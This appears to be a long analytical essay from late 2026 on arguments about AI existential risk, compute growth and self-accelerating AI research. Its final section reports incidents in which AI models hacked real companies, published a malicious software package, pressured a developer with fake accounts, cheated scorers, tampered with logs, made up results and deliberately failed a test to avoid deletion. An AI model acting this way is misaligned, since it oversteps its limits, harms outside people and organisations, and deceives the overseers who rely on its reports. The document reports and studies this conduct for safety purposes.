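Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better to keep running. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the agent would do better to keep running in 99% of the possible assignments.

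The proof is sound, but "most" refers to ways of shuffling rewards, not to systems that anyone would train. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral value of these acts rank another act above helping, but we can't infer from this what a fairly decent person will do. Developers choose rewards for a purpose. They may choose badly, but that would have to be argued separately.

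The agent in the proof also differs from a trained model in that it maximises its reward by definition. A trained model that scored well may be pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later suggested, in what they called speculation, that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a system, and that most of these goals would lead it to seek power.

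Thorstad also uses the method to argue against its own conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of linked, harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the outside world has three, the highest reward lies in Dreamland in 80% of the shuffles, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If a sophisticated agent would see that the 12 states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Otherwise, developers could easily make it harmless by adding a Dreamland.

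An earlier proof by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has a similar weakness. Their agent divides the universe into regions and moves resources from those it values little to those it values more. It would strip the region where people live if it gave that region a low weight. But the weights are an input to the model, and the same mathematics shows that the agent would send resources to that region if its weight were high.

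Even an agent that would benefit from power may not seize it. Thorstad notes that money would help him reach many goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for danger requires agents to want power enough to disempower everyone to get it, which is a much stronger claim than the claim that power is useful.

### Rational agents with random aims

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow concedes more to those worried about AI than Thorstad does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he assumes that a superintelligence's aims are drawn at random from all possible aims, and asks what it would rationally do. He finds that it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

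When an agent with random aims has three or more options, it is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If an option leads to one certain outcome, its expected utility is a single random draw. If it could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, its expected utility is the average of four draws, which varies only half as much. An option whose expected utility varies more is more likely to rank highest (and also lowest). In Gallow's illustration, the three options have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

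Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. A system that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to make itself cleverer first. And keeping a very disruptive system running may leave more to chance than switching it off. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

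The best reply is that developers deliberately train systems to be persistent, which can make them dangerous even if their aims aren't random. OpenAI had trained the agents in the July test this way, and those given impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat, which can be explained without a theorem about reward shuffling. Arepo (2026) takes the opposing view in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept is too unclear to have predicted much and that people are wrong to use it to interpret the July events. Looking for a way round one test is certainly very different from seeking power whatever the goal.

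These criticisms most weaken the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose confidence rests partly on the claim that few possible aims are safe. Carlsmith's estimate depends less on that claim. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point and compare AI systems with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Which aims training produces is an empirical question, and neither the theorems nor the criticisms of them can settle it.

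### Intelligent enough to win, too limited to reconsider

Gallow's assumption of random aims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), object that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis it means skill at finding means to a given end, but in the claim that AI will surpass people it means general intelligence, which in humans includes asking whether an end is worth pursuing.

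On this view, a machine with general intelligence could reconsider whether to make paperclips. If Bostrom instead means a machine that is skilled only at finding means to its goal, he has to explain why that skill would be enough to defeat humanity. Thorstad calls the resulting machine a wise fool, clever enough to take over the world but treated in the theorems as too simple to understand a reason not to.

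The usual answer is that understanding a reason doesn't make anyone act on it. A fraudster may know exactly why victims object to fraud. Thorstad himself points to evidence that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgements, so a superintelligence would probably understand that people don't want to lose control, but it might not care. Reflection might also leave it with a new aim no safer than the old one. Müller and Cannon show that nobody should assume a very intelligent system would stubbornly pursue a single goal, but not that reflection would lead it to anything good for people.

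### Whether AI systems want anything

A more common objection is that computers don't have goals. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but doubts that people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry suspects that machine learning experts are projecting the nature of evolved creatures onto machines, and would like to hear more from psychologists and biologists about what having a goal involves.

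Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, used to hold this view. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was far from clear that it would have any. The recording never came out. Gowers thinks one reason was that his side of it consisted of "layer-1" arguments, objections that people raise when they first consider a subject and that already have well-known replies. He had also avoided reading about the subject, as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to stop eating meat.

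The reply that changed Gowers's mind depends largely on how "want" is defined. Cheung quotes him as now using the word to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which a system has as a result of its training. This definition doesn't require feelings. People already say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, and they can predict what it will do next without knowing what it feels. On this definition, Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", and he thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have settled the question.

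That takes care of only the first factor in the probability of extinction, which Cheung sets out as

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

W means that AI systems have wants at all, K that they wish to kill people, and A that they are able to do so. P(W) is close to 1, so the product depends almost entirely on the other two factors. Gowers hasn't settled on a value for the product and says he is far too uncertain to push a position on anyone. He has still joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new AI safety institute. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

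So the objection fails if it is about consciousness. Boudry's version is stronger, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive for its own sake and nothing automatically gives a language model the same drive. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive. Whether training produces systems that resist interruption is the same empirical question that the theorems did not settle.

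Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Nielsen thinks the basic problem is how much power superintelligence would give to anyone who had it, partly by making dangerous technologies easier to create. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries much more about some people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. That is a reason to describe the danger differently, but it could also be a reason to fear it more.

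### Who profits from the warnings

In *The Big Whine* (September 2026), the economist Dean Baker suggests several reasons why the heads of AI companies keep telling everyone how dangerous their products are. Saying that a machine could destroy humanity makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to increasingly sceptical investors. Frightened politicians might also pass regulation that came with subsidies, or that protected the companies from lawsuits after a lesser disaster, such as an AI system wiping out a bank's records. Baker argues that executives who truly believed their own warnings would shut their companies down. A fertiliser maker that discovered its product caused cancer, he says, would not announce the fact and keep shipping it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats extinction as a story that the AI industry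 has imposed.

This explanation fits some facts badly. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* pointed out that if the story served the big technology companies, their leaders should have been promoting it loudly, yet Elon Musk was then the only current head of one to say outright that AI posed an existential risk, though that count is nearly two years old. The warnings also seem to have backfired as advertising. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who are baffled that the public believed them. And some of the people giving warnings have given up jobs. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives".

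Even if Baker is right about every motive, and executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings would only be uninformative. A reader who put the probability of extinction at 5% before hearing them should still put it at 5% afterwards. The warnings should lower that estimate only if they were more likely in a world where AI was safe, and Baker gives no reason to think so. A company can behave disgracefully and still be selling something dangerous, as a fertiliser company would if it kept selling a carcinogen.

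Baker allows that extinction is possible, though he thinks a nuclear war started by Donald Trump is a far greater danger. His suspicion is most useful when applied to the remedies that companies propose. If a firm asks for regulation that would shield it from liability, its interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the proposal closely, whatever p is. The case for danger doesn't depend on what executives say, and anyone can check Carlsmith's premises without trusting the people who sell AI.

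### Attention for present harms

The last objection is that superintelligence gets far too much attention while highly capable models that already exist urgently need governing. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes this case for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that says it takes long-term risks seriously. Critics raised similar objections to the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Lajoie and Sridhar) objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

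The best direct test found evidence against the claim that worry about existential risk crowds out worry about AI's immediate harms, though the claim is plausible because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more.

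An experiment of this kind measures what people say shortly after reading something. It can't show how a legislature divides its time over several years or where a foundation sends its grants, so crowding out could still happen in those settings. Proof of distraction also wouldn't establish how large p is.

The more serious conflict is over what governments should do. Independent testing of models would help against both kinds of harm. Restricting the most powerful models to a few trusted companies might reduce the risk of extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source. They also warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would leave people worse off if AI turns out to be normal. Anyone proposing to fund precautions has to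 consider that harm, as well as the harm from having too little protection if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

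## How fast growth in compute could raise AI capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to adapt to AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect one chance to get superintelligence right. Part of this disagreement is about how fast AI is improving and whether using AI for research speeds up that improvement, both of which researchers can measure. Companies buy chips to train models. When the models become more capable, companies earn more money from them to spend on chips, and can also use them to do more of the research that produces the next model. If the effect on research is strong enough, progress could accelerate even if nobody bought another chip.

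### From money to training compute

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI's.

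Training compute grows because developers spend more and because chips deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5× a year, while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2× a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's direct measurement of about 5× a year since 2020.

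Training compute can't keep growing this much faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5× a year, so the largest training runs take up about twice as large a share of the world's AI computing power every year. At that rate, a 1% share would reach 100% in under seven years. Leading developers still have some room to expand because most AI chips probably belong to others, but Epoch AI expects them to depend much more on total chip production within a few years.

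Developers have also raised training compute by making training runs about 1.4× longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worth it, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would then grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

### Getting more from each chip

Algorithmic efficiency also improves as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that it improves about 3.5× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3×, based on the falling price of using AI after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute", which on these figures grows roughly 15× to 17× a year.

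AI prices have fallen faster than efficiency gains alone would imply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average. It dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year.

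Falling prices matter for AI research because a company can soon afford to run many copies of a model that was at first too expensive to use. If an AI system could do a piece of research for $50,000 today, the same work would cost about $300 in two years at a 13-fold annual price decline.

### From compute to capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mostly tasks from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it studied, and about every 131 days since 2023.

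| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double (or halve) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× to 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | falls 13× | about 3 months |
| Length of task, since 2023 | 7× | 4.3 months |

This test no longer measures the newest models well. The longest horizon METR has published is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at about 17 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The same model's horizon for succeeding four times out of five was only about three hours. Results can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) got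 a horizon of 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust. The doubling every 131 days therefore describes progress only up to about spring 2026, and nobody has an equally good measurement since then.

Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score then rose by 14 points a year, whereas models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI found a similar change in three of the four measures it examined. A new technique can therefore speed up progress considerably without feedback from AI-run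 research, which makes such feedback harder to detect.

### Mathematics and messier work

AI has improved most dramatically in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

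In late 2026, AI helped settle mathematical questions that nobody had been able to answer, unlike benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. These models can find long chains of new ideas, at least when they get feedback on whether each attempt works, so it is no longer plausible that they only recombine solutions they have seen.

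A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward only the correct ones. No similar check exists for a business strategy or a choice of research direction, whose results may take years to arrive and have many causes. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, some of its staff's real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

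AI research lies somewhere between these extremes. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster or how a model scores on a test. It is much harder to judge which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of scarce computing time. Laboratory science is harder still to automate, and in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical parts of research to advance less by 2030 than the digital parts. An intelligence explosion could still begin in software and reach laboratories later.

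### Good's argument and a simple model of feedback

The statistician Irving John Good first set out the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one in turn, and Good concluded that the process would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

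Good's premises show that improvement would continue, but not that it would accelerate. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, an endless series would add up to only twice the first. Improvement would accelerate only if better AI sped up research by more than the remaining problems slowed it down.

A simple model makes this exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed number of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

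growth rate of A = k × L^a × A^(−d)

Here a is how strongly extra labour speeds up research, d is how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and k is a constant that covers everything else, including the chips available for experiments. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

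growth rate of A = k × A^(a − d)

Growth speeds up if a is greater than d and fades if a is less than d. If they are equal, A keeps doubling at a steady pace.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a value of about 0.55 for a, which means doubling labour makes research about 46% faster. Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months, slightly quicker than the present pace. The table compares two values of d, equally far above and below 0.55.

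| Doubling of A | Ideas get harder slowly (d = 0.35) | Ideas get harder quickly (d = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 6th | 3 months | 12 months |
| 11th | 1.5 months | 24 months |

The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under three years with d at 0.35 and ten years with d at 0.75. In the faster case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 46 months, so some limit it leaves out would have to slow growth before then. Growth in the slower case fades only if the number of chips stays fixed. If companies kept adding chips exponentially, software efficiency would settle into steady exponential growth.

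The model assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling computation doubles useful labour, neither of which is true today. But the example shows that the result depends heavily on d, which is why two people who agree about every current growth rate can disagree about the next five years.

### Whether the feedback has begun

There is now some direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions, estimated how much such a rise would speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code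 would give √8, or about 2.8 times, the research output per person. Research also needs compute for experiments, so if compute stayed the same, Greenblatt's exponent would give an overall speedup of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's earlier scores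 may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the result was higher than some well-informed people had predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

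If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software progress must have become two to three times as fast, because capability also depends on training compute. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Kwa's central estimate in July was only about 2.5 times, from coding agents alone. Models have improved since then, but much of the difference comes from the assumptions.

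Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This would make the feedback weaker than METR's figure suggests, because part of it would depend on continued spending on chips.

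### Reasons it might fade

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that its defenders have not supported with enough evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that in fields such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

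The standard evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the feedback model, this finding is evidence against Thorstad's argument, though it sounds like strong support for it. Over the four decades studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of the number of transistors therefore required only a fifth of a doubling in research effort. If every doubling had also doubled the supply of researchers, as the model assumes for AI, progress would have accelerated. Good ideas for AI software could run out sooner than they did for chips, but this would stop an intelligence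 explosion only if ideas got harder to find fast enough.

Whether gains in capability look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Epoch AI's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points each year while effective compute multiplied, which fits Thorstad's pattern. METR's time horizon, measured on many of the same models, has grown exponentially. Neither scale is clearly the better measure of intelligence. The feedback depends on how much useful research a model can do. A gain of a few index points might barely change that, or it might let a model finish projects it previously could not.

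Experiments are a more serious limit. A three-month training run still takes three months when the researchers think faster. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute makes research about 3.5 times as fast, and the true effect could be smaller if good experiments have no substitute. Defenders of the feedback argument reply that faster researchers can design smaller experiments, find mistakes before they waste a run, and choose better ideas to test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress is closely tied to compute, so that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. On that assumption software could not take off alone, but the paper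 acknowledges that the assumption is contestable.

Chips and power stations take longer to build than software. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, fourteen months after Epoch AI's update. That would be about two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2, which is much slower growth than the 5× annual increase in training compute.

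Money may also run short. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. If that spending quadrupled each year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years, more than twice what the whole industry now invests. Investors would pay that only if they expected AI to earn much more than it does today. AI might earn that much if it could do a large share of the world's work, but that money would come only after AI became that capable, so it could not have funded the compute needed to get there.

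These limits make it hard to believe that training compute will grow at its present rate into the 2030s. They do much less to rule out a burst of software progress on chips that companies already own. Even if efficiency improves only at its present rate, a fixed stock of chips will become about 30 to 40 times as productive in three years. No one knows whether that would be enough to reach superintelligence, but a developer that reached it would not need the growth to continue.

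### Measurements that would settle it

Self-reports can't settle how much AI helps researchers. Kwa recalls that programmers in a METR trial with early-2025 tools believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about the same amount. The best test would assign the same researchers to work with and without AI, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative. But it has become difficult to run because, as METR (2026) found, programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments that participants would be more willing to complete.

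A company could measure *a* by giving some teams more AI labour while holding their compute for experiments fixed, and seeing how much faster they made progress. It could measure *d* by recording how much labour and compute each further doubling in efficiency required. Companies already have much of this information but keep it secret because it would help their competitors. Evaluators also need longer tasks than METR's current ones, with people judging the results, to find out whether models' skill in mathematics extends to choosing what to investigate.

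Repeating METR's assessment every few months at several companies, with fewer redactions, would provide the most telling evidence. If Anthropic's pace rose from two to three and then five times the old rate, while its experiment compute grew no faster than before, the feedback would be strong enough to keep speeding up progress. If the pace stayed near two, or rose only when the company bought more chips, Thorstad's doubts would look much stronger.

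## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Faster progress increases the danger described by Carlsmith and MIRI only if capable systems also act against people's wishes. Evidence on whether they do can show what a system is able to do, what it tends to do in tests, or what it tends to do in real use, and people often confuse the three. In 2026, much of this evidence came from tests of hacking ability that went wrong and accidentally revealed something about how the systems tend to behave.

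### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which computers the model could attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking, as is standard in such tests.

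| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public store of Python software, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security firm's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on concluding that they were real |
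| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case, but it had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used invented identities to press a real developer into approving harmful code.

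In OpenAI's much larger Hugging Face incident, agents set up a message board to share ways of cheating. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the incident with METR, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

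Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Several of these exercises had no legitimate solution, or none that the model could find. AISI saw the same pattern in another exercise that was impossible by mistake. In that exercise, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

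### Why Anthropic called the conduct reckless

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had kept writing, in the reasoning text they produce before acting, that everything around them was simulated. By September, largely because of experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic had decided that it should not have taken those statements at face value.

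Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So it could identify a real system, but tended not to during the task.

The researchers also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

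Reminders of the rules became much less effective within a few steps. When a message restating which systems were in scope came immediately before the model's next step, 90% of runs stopped, compared with 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic therefore called the conduct reckless, meaning that the models were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A strength of this judgement is that it doesn't require knowing what the models "really" believed, since the evidence about that is weak. The description fits Mythos 5 best and fits Opus 4.7 less well. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

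Anthropic found no attempt in its four cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is only partly reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted in 27% of its answers that it might be causing real harm when told that operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A model can therefore mislead its overseers without deleting logs. OpenAI's agents did try to interfere with logs, so the absence of concealment in Anthropic's cases can't be generalised to other systems.

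### From tests to real use

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which together involved seven runs. At AISI, nine of 43 runs (21%) went wrong. Neither figure measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Only about 2% of Anthropic's transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no outside system to attack. AISI had asked a model without safeguards to hack something and had left internet access open.

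The best evidence about deployment comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by making up results and hiding what they had done. These agents were doing real work, so faulty test design can't explain all such behaviour. But 44 incidents could be a high or low rate, depending on how many tasks the agents did, and AI company staff may use agents quite differently from other people.

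Newer models seem to behave better, at least in tests. When Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5. Both newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from newer models being better at noticing a test.

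Tests differ on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaves better or worse than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra drew 34 serious flags in OpenAI's simulated internal tasks, while its predecessor drew 73. But AISI found in its own simulations that Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be right, since a model could be more careful with office work and less careful when told to hack. The difference means that no single number measures how well behaved a model is.

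A model may act differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

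### What the models are able to do

Tests of ability are easier to interpret, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can do it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

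| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

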